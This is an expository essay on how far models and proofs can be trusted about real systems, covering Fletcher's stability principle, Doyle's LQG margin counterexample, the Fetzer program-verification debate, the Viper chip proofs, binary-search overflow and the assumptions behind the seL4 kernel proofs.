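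Fletcher's argument for the principle starts from how people use models in place of real things. A model never represents its target with perfect precision, so modellers are entitled to infer that the target has a property only if sufficiently similar things have it too. Similar models represent those things, and the modellers could have used any of them equally well. If some of these models lacked the property, the modellers would have had equally good grounds for denying that the target has it.

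One objection is that some quantities can be counted exactly, so there seems to be no imprecision to allow for. For example, if treated rabbits have litters of ten on average and untreated ones have litters of six, the number of young born is not vague. Fletcher replies that when a measurement can distinguish every value from every other, the right neighbourhood of a value contains only that value, so the principle is trivially satisfied.

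The reply works as long as the count is certain. The impossibility of the Königsberg walk is not stable under small changes to the count, because adding a bridge between any two pieces of land, or removing any one bridge, would have made the walk possible. Someone who is sure of the count can use Euler's conclusion, but for someone who might have missed a ferry, the relevant models include one with an extra crossing, in which the walk is possible.

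Another objection comes from geophysics. Researchers infer the density of the Earth's interior from the seismic waves of earthquakes, and arbitrarily small changes in the recordings can produce arbitrarily large changes in the calculated densities. Similar phenomena then seem to correspond to very different models. Fletcher answers that geophysicists first alter the problem by regularisation, which restores stability by favouring densities that do not vary wildly over short distances. He takes this as evidence that scientists follow the principle in practice, which is plausible. But the stability depends on assuming that the Earth's density is fairly smooth, and this bridging assumption needs its own evidence.

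### Does nature have to be stable?

Fletcher's principle does not imply that unstable behaviour cannot be real, or that a model which exhibits it must be a bad one. Some of the mathematicians who founded the theory of dynamical systems (systems whose state changes by a fixed rule) held views close to these. In 1937 Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin defined what is now called *structural stability*. A system is structurally stable if every system with a sufficiently similar rule has the same qualitative pattern of behaviour, for instance the same resting points, which neighbouring paths approach or leave in the same way. Researchers then began to demand structural stability of any good model of a physical system. John Guckenheimer and Philip Holmes criticised this demand in 1983, calling it the "stability dogma".

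Under the dogma that we should reject models that are not structurally stable, we would have to reject the frictionless pendulum. The model pendulum swings for ever, but even the slightest friction would eventually bring it to rest, so the model is not structurally stable. Yet a little friction hardly changes the time one swing takes. Under Fletcher's principle, we may keep the model and use it to predict the next few swings, but not conclude that any real pendulum swings for ever. Guckenheimer and Holmes proposed much the same, that only properties that survive small changes to the system are physically relevant.

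James Clerk Maxwell drew attention to instability decades before Duhem. In *Matter and Motion*, he wrote that "like causes produce like effects" only when small variations in the initial circumstances lead to small variations in the final state. He thought that many systems satisfy this condition and some do not. His 1873 essay *Determinism and Free Will* gives the example of the little spore that blights all the potatoes, and describes points at which influences too small for a finite being to take account of may have results of the greatest importance. Maxwell's remarks are about how things behave, whether or not anyone models them, while Fletcher's principle is about what people may conclude from their models.

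The philosopher John Earman's principle on idealisations is closer to Fletcher's, since it too is a necessary condition. According to Earman, an effect in a model is not a genuine physical effect if it disappears when the idealisations are removed. For example, physicists can derive a perfectly sharp change from liquid to vapour in statistical mechanics only by assuming infinitely many particles. A kettle contains finitely many, so by Earman's principle the perfect sharpness is not physical. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield adds that a weaker version of such behaviour already occurs before the idealised limit, and that this version is the real one. In a kettle it would be an extremely steep change, but not a perfectly sharp one. Earman and Butterfield are deciding what is physically real, whereas Fletcher's principle concerns what we can infer. The difference matters for the solar system,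 where Fletcher's principle might leave us unable to infer that the planets will stay in orbit for ever, but would give us no reason to think that they won't.

### How fast can a small error grow?

Duhem wanted a proof that small errors in the premises lead to small errors in the conclusion, along with limits on both errors, so that a physicist who knows how accurate the data are can work out how accurate the prediction is. A standard theorem gives such limits for laws of motion.

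Suppose that a model's state x changes at the rate f(x), while the state y of the real system changes at the rate g(y). Suppose also that f and g never differ by more than e at any state, and that f has *Lipschitz constant* L, which means that

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for all states a and b.

So L limits how strongly the model's rate of change can depend on its state. Start both systems in the same state and let D be the distance between them at time t. There are only two reasons for D to grow. The laws themselves disagree, which contributes at most e, and the states have already moved apart, which contributes at most LD. Hence D grows at a rate of at most LD + e, and it follows that

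D ≤ (e/L)(exp(Lt) − 1).

With L = 1 and e = 0.001, the bound is about 0.0017 at t = 1, 0.15 at t = 5 and 22 at t = 10. If the quantity being forecast is about 1 in size, the theorem supports forecasts up to t = 5 that are accurate to within about 15 per cent. At t = 10 the bound is more than twenty times the quantity, so the theorem supports no useful forecast, even though the model and the evidence for it are the same.

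Improving the model extends the useful forecast only slowly. Making e a thousand times smaller extends it from t = 5 to about t = 12, because each tenfold improvement adds the same 2.3 units of time. If the starting states also differ by an amount δ, the bound gains a term δ·exp(Lt), so better measurements of the starting state extend the forecast no faster.

Nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the laws, since some systems reach the bound exactly. If the model's law is x′ = Lx, the real one is y′ = Ly + e, and both start at zero, then x stays at zero while y follows the formula. Other systems stay far below the bound. The law x′ = −x has L = 1, but if the real law is y′ = −y + e and both start at the same value, the two states never differ by more than e. A large bound therefore shows only that this theorem gives no reason to trust the forecast. The forecast may still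 be good, and someone who knows more about the system may have a reason to trust it.

The value of e has to come from outside the theorem. Engineers might test a machine for months and find that its behaviour never departs from the model by more than 0.001, but the theorem requires that bound to hold in every state, including those the tests never reached.

### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

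In control engineering the size of the tolerable error can decide whether a machine works. A controller reads a machine's sensors and sends commands to its motors or valves, and engineers design it from a model of the machine. The *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, is the controller that minimises the long-run average of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu,

where x is the state of the machine and u the command. The weights Q and R express how much the designer minds deviations and effort. The LQR uses perfect knowledge of the state, and a theorem guarantees that it tolerates a large error in the model. Suppose that the motors respond m times as strongly as the model assumes. For every m above a half, without any upper limit, the loop of machine and controller still *settles*, which means that disturbances die away. (Engineers call such a loop stable, in a different sense from Fletcher's.) The range of m over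 which a loop settles is its gain margin.

Sensors usually give noisy measurements of only part of the state. The *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller therefore includes a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from the measurements and the model. A theorem ensures that the best filter and the best regulator, designed separately, together form the best controller. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström say the method is popular partly because it is automatic and gives an optimal result. They add that engineers used it for spacecraft and aircraft, where good models were often available.

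It was natural to ask what margin an LQG controller guarantees. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in an abstract of three words, "There are none." The paper's counterexample is a machine with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, y is the only measurement, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The controller is designed to minimise q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Without control, the state grows exponentially. The optimal command u is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and the predicted y, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

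Now let the motor deliver mu instead of u, while the filter goes on making its predictions with u. The loop has four variables, two true states and two estimates, and its behaviour depends on a polynomial of degree four. *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works this out in full. The loop can settle only if all the polynomial's coefficients are positive, and two of them contain m, which gives the conditions

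d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

Rearranged, they become

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

As q and σ grow, so do f and d, and both limits on m approach 1. With d = f = 10,000, the loop becomes unstable if the motor is one part in a million stronger than the model assumes. The margin is lost because the controller uses the filter's estimates in place of the true state. With the true state, the LQR for the same machine is stable whenever m exceeds 2/f. Since f is always greater than 4, it remains stable even with a motor at half its assumed strength, as the general theorem guarantees.

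The margins are poor for ordinary values too, not only for extreme ones like 10,000. The table gives figures from *doyle counterexample*, a note on control engineer Sigurd Skogestad's website. All the LQR and LQG rows use q = 1.

| Controller for Doyle's machine | Lowest m | Highest m |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, state fully known | 0.47 | no limit |
| LQG, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| LQG, σ = 10¹² | 0.90 | 1.0000002 |
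| LQG with retuned filter noise, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 |
| LQG with retuned filter noise, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 |
| Simple PID controller | 0.33 | no limit |

A PID controller reacts to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. It is not optimal for this model by the LQG criterion, but it tolerates a far larger error in the model than the LQG controller does. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) finds that, in a version of the example with discrete time steps, the LQG loop settles only for m between 0.9802 and 1.0007. Doyle notes that it is easy to construct machines that do not run away by themselves but have equally small LQG margins.

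The theorem that the LQG controller is optimal for its model remains true throughout. The LQG loop is also consistent with Fletcher's principle. The roots of the polynomial move continuously with m, so every LQG loop that settles at m = 1 also settles for all m close enough to 1, which makes settling a stable property of each design. But "close enough" may mean within one part in a hundred million, and no motor is that consistent. A proof that some margin exists is therefore of little use to an engineer without a figure for the margin's size, which Duhem also required.

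*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives such a figure for individual designs. It proves that an LQG loop settles as long as the model's error stays below a threshold, which the paper calculates from the system's properties. This is consistent with Doyle's finding that no single margin covers every system, because the threshold varies between systems and can be arbitrarily small. Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test each design's margins.

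### Proofs about whole families of models

As a remedy, Doyle suggested giving up some of the filter's optimality by designing it as if the machine were subject to additional, fictitious noise. The rows with retuned filter noise in the table show how well this kind of adjustment can work. A more general remedy is *robust control*, in which engineers prove that a controller works for every model in a family, not just one.

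*Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020) describes such families as sets of models around a nominal one. In the simplest case, the family contains every model

G = Ĝ + Δ, with ‖Δ‖∞ < ε,

where Ĝ is the nominal model and Δ an unknown error. The expression ‖Δ‖∞ stands for the greatest factor by which Δ can amplify a steady oscillation of any frequency. In another version the error is proportional to the model, so that G = (1 + Δ)Ĝ. A motor whose strength is uncertain by 10 per cent belongs to a family of this sort with ε = 0.1.

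One proof can cover infinitely many models because it needs only a bound on the unknown error Δ. A signal going round the loop passes through Δ, which multiplies its size by less than ε, and then through the rest of the loop, which is known. If the known part never amplifies a signal by more than 1/ε, the signal comes back smaller than it left and cannot build up, whatever Δ is. So engineers only have to check the known part, and a natural goal is to minimise its greatest amplification over all frequencies. The theory of how to do this is called H∞ control. In a paper submitted in 1988, Doyle and his co-authors contrast it with H₂ theory, which researchers had studied heavily in the 1960s in the form of LQG.

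A proof about a family of models still needs the bridging assumption that the real machine behaves like some member of the family. This is much weaker than assuming that the machine behaves exactly like the nominal model, and tests can support it far better. Engineers can measure a hundred motors and find them all within 10 per cent of the assumed strength, but they will never find one that matches it exactly. Designing for the whole family usually means losing some performance, because a controller that must work for every member is seldom the best one for the nominal model.

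The older LQR guarantee is also a theorem about a family, and engineers still rely on it. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares controllers that suppress wing rock, an unwanted rolling oscillation of aircraft. At the flight condition examined, a competing design has margins as large as those of the LQR. The paper still counts it as an advantage of the LQR that its margins at the control inputs are guaranteed at every flight condition a production aircraft would have to cover. These margins concern errors in the strength and timing of the response, not everything the model leaves out, and the paper notes that nobody has yet computed them with the aircraft's side forces included.

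## Can a running program be proved correct at all?

A program is easier to confuse with a mathematical object than a motor is with the equation that describes it, because a program's text is as exact as a formula and people can prove things about it in much the same way. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces the practice to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct. Robert Floyd published their method in general form in 1967.

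The method is to find a statement that is true every time a run reaches a certain point in the program. Take a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. It starts with i = 0 and total = 0. Then, as long as i is less than n, it adds 1 to i and adds the new i to the total. At the start of each round, total = i(i + 1)/2. This is true in the first round, where both sides are 0, and if it is true in one round it is true in the next, because

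i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.

When the program stops, i equals n, so the total is n(n + 1)/2. The proof covers every n, which no amount of testing could do.

On a machine whose largest whole number is 2,147,483,647, a common limit for 32-bit numbers, the program nevertheless fails from n = 65,536 onwards because the total no longer fits. The proof is still valid because it is about numbers with no upper limit. One can prove a new theorem that takes the machine's limit into account, but it would not show what happens on a machine with a faulty memory chip.

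The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who built on Floyd's work, wrote in 1969 that programming is an exact science. He argued that people can, in principle, find out from a program's text all the consequences of executing it, "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Fetzer set out to refute this view.

### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional society for computing. Its charge is that the phrase "program verification" trades on an ambiguity. A program may be an algorithm, which is a logical structure, or it may be something that makes a machine behave in a certain way. With some help from Fetzer's later replies to critics, the argument comes to this:

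1. A proof can give certainty only about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
2. A running program is a process in a complex physical system.
3. People can know how a physical system will behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. So no proof can make it certain what a running program will do.
5. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee, by proof, how programs will perform.
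6. So program verification cannot achieve its purpose, even in theory.

Step 4, the weak conclusion, follows from the first three steps. It applies the regress argument's conclusion about bridges to computers, and it seems correct. Step 6, the strong conclusion, also needs step 5, a claim about what computer scientists are trying to do. Someone who verifies programs to find errors, or to have better grounds for trusting them, can accept step 4 without being troubled by step 6.

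Many readers took Fetzer to be making an even stronger claim, that verification is a waste of time. That follows only if evidence short of certainty is worthless, and by that standard calculating the load on a bridge would be a waste of time too. Fetzer was partly to blame for this reading. Three critics summarised his article as holding, among other things, that there is little to gain and much to lose from fruitless efforts to guarantee reliability, and he called the summary reasonable, provided that its fifth step stood for the view of verification's supporters. Yet he also protested on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, that he had always allowed verification to exist "as a branch of applied mathematics".

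Whether step 5 is fair depends largely on what Hoare claimed. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport 2012), a bibliography of the debate, reproduces a passage in which Hoare looks forward to proofs covering the program, its compiler (which translates it for the machine) and the hardware. Confidence in the results would then be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Hoare thus accepts step 4, since he makes an exception for physical failure. But in the same passage he also speaks of establishing the hardware's correctness with mathematical certainty. *Mathematical checking of programs* (1986), a post to an online forum on computer risks, quotes and quibbles with remarks from that year in which Hoare called proof "technically, a completely reliable method" for ensuring that programs are correct. Fetzer was therefore criticizing a view that Hoare did express in his bolder sentences,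 though not in everything he wrote.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already argued, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), that program verification was bound to fail because nobody scrutinises proofs about programs the way mathematicians scrutinise proofs of theorems. A published proof is not enough to make a theorem believable. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, exchanged proofs of contradictory results, and neither could find an error in the other's. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues listen to the proof, referee it, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code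 and gets back a 20,000-line verification that no one will ever read, so anyone who trusts it does so blindly.

Their objection concerns whether the proof is right, whereas Fetzer's would apply even to a proof that every mathematician had checked. Fetzer thought they had confused formal proofs with the sketches that mathematicians publish.

Proof checkers, programs that test whether each step of a formal proof follows the rules, have since removed most of the force of the social objection, because they can check a proof that no one finds interesting. De Millo and colleagues considered fully automatic verification out of the question, and predicted that for a real-life program the answer would never be "VERIFIED". The proofs about seL4, the core of an operating system, have shown that prediction to be wrong. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that a colleague of the editor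 reprinting their article had accused it of polemical overreach, and on this point the accusation is fair.

Two of their other points have held up better. The requirements for a program start out informal and the program is formal, so someone has to get from one to the other by an informal step, which no proof covers. They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who are sure that a system cannot fail remove its safeguards. For example, the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified.

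### The Moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The Moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat did not believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the warning system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

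Smith argues that a program and its specification are both descriptions in terms of some model of the world. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. Because this relates one description to the other, Smith wanted to call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. If the designers' model of the sky contains no Moon, the program can satisfy its specification and the station will still report missiles when the Moon rises. We can call the difference between the modelled environment and the real one the *model gap*.

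In Smith's other example, the specification for a factoring program requires it to find two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets this specification, then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. If they add the condition that neither number may be 1, they might get −1 and −14. The difference between what a specification requires and what people want is the *requirement gap*.

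Fetzer questions whether the computer will do what the program prescribes. At Thule, the computer could have done exactly that and still brought the world closer to war. Better hardware reduces only the first risk, and Smith's worry about the second seems to matter more in practice. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, observes that many "bugs" in released programs are situations or uses that nobody anticipated, rather than program errors.

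In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) objects that Smith generalises too far. He argues that a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small numbers is about numbers, so it needs no simplified model of the world. He adds that if people could know the world only through models, they could never tell whether any model fitted it (George Berkeley made the same objection to John Locke's theory of perception). Both points are good arguments against the claim that all thinking distorts its subject, but they do not change the problem with the warning system. Its designers could have found out about the Moon by observing the sky, without a model, but proving the program correct would not have prompted them to do so.

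### The replies to Fetzer

In a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, since he cited no published claim that verification gives an absolute guarantee, and complained that his argument would count against most of theoretical computer science. The editor, Peter Denning, replied that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

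The letter from Ardis and colleagues makes a sound objection to step 5, at least as a description of the whole field. It also points out an error Fetzer made about assembly language, the notation closest to the machine's own instructions. He had written that programs in it do not lend themselves to verification, and he admitted that this might be "literally false". But the ten signatories never identified a false premise among the first three, and their statement that others had carefully drawn the limits of proof suggests that they accepted the weak conclusion. In his reply, printed below the letter, Fetzer denied having called verification useless. His point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

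Calmer critics said openly that they wanted something other than certainty. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young described verification as a way to predict very accurately how programs will run, and thought the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart was small enough to ignore. John Dobson and Brian Randell argued that a proof is a reason for believing that a program will run correctly, not an explanation of why it does. All five treat a proof as evidence, which is a good reply to the strong conclusion but does not address the weak one.

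The logician Barwise pointed out that people who prove theorems about a model easily forget that it is a model, a mistake he named the Fallacy of Identification. The word "program" encourages this mistake because it can refer to an abstract text or to the copy of that text in a particular machine. Proofs are about the text, while Fetzer was writing about the copy. Applying a proof to the copy requires judging how well a model fits the machine, as in all applied mathematics. Barwise thought that models of computers fit better than most, because people build computers and know how they work. Verifying a running program is therefore possible in the same sense as predicting an eclipse, which also depends on how well a model fits.

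This seems right, but proofs about programs differ from other applied mathematics in one respect. Barwise says that nearly true axioms lead to nearly true conclusions "if the world is continuous enough", and programs are a bad case for that assumption. As De Millo and colleagues noted, changing a single bit can wreck a program, while large changes sometimes go unnoticed. Digital circuits help by treating a range of voltages as the same bit, so most small physical disturbances have no effect. But a disturbance that does flip a bit can have almost any effect. A computer usually matches its model exactly and occasionally departs from it altogether, so an engineer cannot simply allow a margin for error, as with a motor that always differs slightly from its model.

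By February 1990 the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in a letter to Barwise's column that essentially everyone accepted that a strict mathematical proof cannot show that a physical computer will execute a program correctly. No one in the debate denied that people can prove theorems about models of programs, or that they do so to learn something about real machines. The two sides still disagreed about how much such a theorem is worth.

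### What was proved of Viper

Whether a running program can be proved correct depends on exactly what is proved, and *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989) shows how easily people lose track of that. The paper discusses Viper, a microprocessor that a research establishment of the British Ministry of Defence designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. The designers kept Viper simple so that others could prove things about it, and described it at several levels of detail. Cohn carried out the proofs at Cambridge with a theorem-proving program called HOL.

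| Description of Viper | What it covers | What Cohn reports |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | The effect of each instruction on the memory and visible registers | The standard for the levels below |
| Major state level | Each instruction as a sequence of events | Proved to match the top level |
| Block model | Units such as the decoder, arithmetic unit and memory, and the signals between them | Behaviour derived, but match with the top level not proved |
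| Gate-level design | The logic circuits | Checked by a form of simulation, not proved |

The completed proof at the major state level did not establish that Viper could add, because the same symbol stood for the arithmetic unit in both descriptions. The work on the block model covered arithmetic, but it assumed that nobody reset the machine in the middle of an instruction. The top-level specification did not mention resetting, so no proof against it could have shown that Viper resets properly.

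Viper's promotional material advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification, and another advertisement extended the claim to the gate-level design. Cohn thought the first claim was perhaps just carelessly worded, but she was prepared to call the second false.

Her work also turned up errors in the top two descriptions, none of which was present in the chips. But manufacture of the chips had begun before the Cambridge proofs, apparently from different design documents, so a fault in the chips could have escaped the proofs just as easily. Cohn made a mistake of her own when she translated the designers' diagram of the block model into logic. She swapped the names of two lines, derived plausible results from the faulty description, and discovered the error much later by chance inspection.

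Cohn signed a letter against Fetzer's article with her colleagues Lawrence Paulson and Michael Gordon. Yet she writes that a proof cannot be about a chip or an intention, which combines steps 1 and 2 of his argument with Smith's requirement gap. Her version is more useful because a buyer can ask which levels a proof covers and under which assumptions, whereas step 4 is equally true of every machine. She said she was not an expert in reliability, but guessed that the correctness of an abstract design still contributed little to the safety of real systems.

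### Does the argument refute itself?

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord has charged that Fetzer's position undermines itself, like using a rule of logic to argue that the same rule is invalid. One possible argument for this is that people check arguments with their brains, which are physical and sometimes fail. If the unreliability of physical processes made it impossible to verify a program, it would also make it impossible to verify an argument, including Fetzer's.

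This charge does not refute the weak conclusion, because someone can consistently give good but uncertain reasons for thinking that no human reasoning is certain. It is a stronger objection to the contrast in step 1. Fetzer allowed that algorithms can be conclusively verified, but Franklin pointed out that people can misread proofs in general, and that includes proofs about algorithms.

*Fetzer* (Ladkin 2019), a message to a mailing list on system safety, gives a shorter refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. If the specification is a logical truth, for example that the program either prints 7 or does not, a one-step proof shows that the program meets it on any hardware. This is correct, and it fits the earlier argument that a proof from necessary premises can only have a necessary conclusion, but the proof does not establish what the program will print.

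Ladkin's earlier article gave a more practical variant, the specification "either the hardware has failed or P", where P is what the program should achieve. If P turns out false, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. But the guarantee is certain only if "failed" covers every way the hardware could depart from its model, and then it does not establish how often P will be true.

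### Proof and testing

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, maintains that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing. This is nearly right, since the weak conclusion does not apply to people who prove what they can and test the rest, as the developers of seL4 do when they measure its speed or check that its interface behaves as they intended. But it does apply to some people who never proposed to give up testing, such as the designers of Euclid, who left out a safeguard, and the sellers of Viper, who claimed a proof about a chip.

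Paulson's other reply is weaker. He points out that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem and has dramatic effects in the real world. But it is a theorem of relativity theory, and physicists believe it holds for real matter because experiments support that theory, so Fetzer could have used the same example to support his own argument.

Paulson argues persuasively that testing has limits too. An experienced driver can take a car round the block and form a fair idea of how it will manage a steep hill. If cars were like computers, he suggests, a car might handle well and yet explode when exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The adding program can fail in a similar way. On the 32-bit machine, it gives the right total for every n from 1 to 65,535 and a wrong one for 65,536, so someone could test all of the first 65,535 values without finding the error.

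## How far down towards the hardware can a proof reach?

The adding program was made up for illustration, but a fault of the same kind remained for two decades in binary search, one of the best-known procedures in computing. Binary search looks for an entry in a sorted list by checking the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls* and also tested it. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's version contained a bug. So did the version Bloch had written for Java's standard library, where the bug went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

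The fault is in the line that finds the middle:

mid = (low + high) / 2

This is correct for integers without an upper limit. Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647, the same 32-bit limit that broke the adding program. Suppose the search has narrowed to the positions between 1,200,000,000 and 1,600,000,000. Their sum, 2,800,000,000, does not fit, so the machine wraps it round to −1,494,967,296 and computes the midpoint as −747,483,648, which is not a position in any list. In Java the program stops with an error, and in C the consequences are unpredictable. The fault can appear only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote his book.

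One of Bloch's repairs is to write

mid = low + (high − low) / 2

which gives 1,200,000,000 + 200,000,000 = 1,400,000,000, with no step too large for the machine. (His first repair for the language C was itself faulty. It let the sum overflow and then reinterpreted the result, but the C standard does not define what happens when such a sum overflows.)

Bloch concluded that a program has to be tested as well as proved correct. That is good advice, but it would not have helped here, because Bentley did test his program and only a test with an enormous list could have exposed the fault. Trying to prove the program correct for 32-bit integers would have exposed it without a test, because the proof has to establish that low + high fits into 32 bits, and it does not always fit.

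### Matching every step

*Refinement* is a proved relation between two models of a system, under which the more abstract model allows everything that the more detailed one does. The usual way to prove it is *forward simulation*. One first chooses a relation R that says which abstract states σ correspond to which concrete states s. Every state in which the concrete system can start must correspond to a possible starting state of the abstract one. Then one proves, for all states, that

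if R(σ, s) holds and the concrete system can step from s to s′, then the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

By induction, every run of the concrete system then has a matching abstract run, because the initial states correspond and each step preserves the correspondence.

Binary search shows how checking the condition can reveal a fault. The abstract program uses unbounded integers, and its midpoint step may pick any position from low to high. Two states correspond if their variables have the same values. From low = 1,200,000,000 and high = 1,600,000,000, the original Java line steps to a midpoint of −747,483,648. The abstract program has no step that leads there, so the proof fails. The proof succeeds with the repaired line because, whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the difference high − low fits into 32 bits and adding half of it to low gives a position in the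 range. An implementation that picked a different position in the range would also satisfy the condition.

Refinement proofs can be chained. If a C program refines a specification and the compiled machine code refines the C program, then the machine code refines the specification. This needs no separate proof. A machine state corresponds to a specification state if some state of the C program corresponds to both, and each step of the machine code has a matching step in C, which has a matching step in the specification. The chain holds only if both proofs use the same description of the C program. If C's integers are unbounded in one proof and 32 bits wide in the other, the proofs are about different programs and can't be chained.

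A property carries over to each lower level of the chain if it rules out some event in every run, such as the kernel writing outside its own memory. Secrecy may not carry over. If a specification lets a scheduler run any waiting program next, an implementation may choose based on the bits of a secret key. The specification allows every step, but anyone who watches the order in which programs run can work out the key.

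### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. The seL4 kernel is small enough for people to prove properties of the whole of it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) did this for its 8,700 lines of C, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checks proofs and helps people construct them.

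Klein and colleagues worked with three layers. The abstract specification describes what each call to the kernel does. For scheduling, it only requires the kernel to pick some program that is ready to run, or to idle. The executable specification describes how the kernel works, and it has programs take turns in order of priority. The bottom layer is the C code, with its pointers and linked lists. They proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Even the abstract specification mostly uses 32-bit machine words, so a fault like Bloch's could not go unnoticed between the layers.

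In the model, programs running on seL4 can change any memory they have access to, in any way and at any time. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. It implies that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it finishes, provided the assumptions hold.

The seL4-specific proofs took 11 person-years. Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification started in earnest, and the verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

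Researchers have since extended the chain in both directions. Above the specification, they proved that it enforces integrity (no program can change data without permission) and confidentiality (no program can learn data without permission). Below the C code, they dealt with the compiler. In 2009 the proof relied on GCC, a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code of its own. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, a separate set of tools now proves that the binary code produced by the compiler has the meaning that the main proof gives to the C code. GCC may contain as many bugs as before, as long as none of them has changed the meaning of this particular kernel. (The other way to stop trusting a compiler is to prove the compiler itself correct, as Xavier Leroy did with CompCert.)

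### Seven assumptions

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything unproved that must be right for the proof's conclusion to hold of the real system. The seL4 developers list theirs in *What the Proofs Assume*, which has seven entries, not counting the soundness of the logic and the proof assistant.

On Arm processors, seL4 contains about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel. If one of these lines restored the wrong value to a register, a program could resume with another program's data in that register, even if every line of C were correct.

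**Hardware.** The processor must behave as its formal model predicts when run within its operating conditions, and it must not have been tampered with. If a bit flips in the tables that record which program may use which memory, a program can gain access that the kernel never granted. Attackers can cause such flips in some memory chips by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, a technique called Rowhammer.

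**Hardware management.** A processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, and recent address translations in a small store called the TLB. The kernel has to clear entries that are no longer valid. If it moved a page of memory from one program to another but left the old translation in place, the first program could keep reading and writing the page. Klein and colleagues relied on ordinary testing to check that the kernel manages these entries correctly.

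About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel and put it in a consistent initial state. The main proof is an induction that starts from this state and shows that every kernel call preserves certain facts, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. If the boot code created two overlapping objects, that fact would be false from the start, and the proof would guarantee nothing about the kernel's later behaviour.

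**Virtual memory.** The kernel's own reads and writes also go through address translation, while the model assumes that memory behaves in a simple, standard way as the kernel runs. The developers justified this assumption by proving a list of conditions, but Isabelle did not require the list to be complete. They write, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". If they missed one, the kernel might write to a different memory location from the one in the model.

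**Direct memory access.** Network cards and disk controllers can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could make a network card write incoming data over the kernel, and none of the kernel's permission checks would stop it. Some machines have a unit that restricts where devices can write. An older version of the list by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind seL4, mentioned work on using that unit to remove the assumption. seL4's *Verified Configurations* still includes the unit among the features that no verified configuration takes into account.

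**Side channels.** The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can pass, which the developers know is false. Two programs that share a cache can affect each other's speed, so one can time its own memory accesses and infer something about what the other was doing. The proof remains valid, but it establishes secrecy only for the channels in the model, which do not include timing. Integrity and functional correctness do not depend on this assumption. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work on closing such channels.

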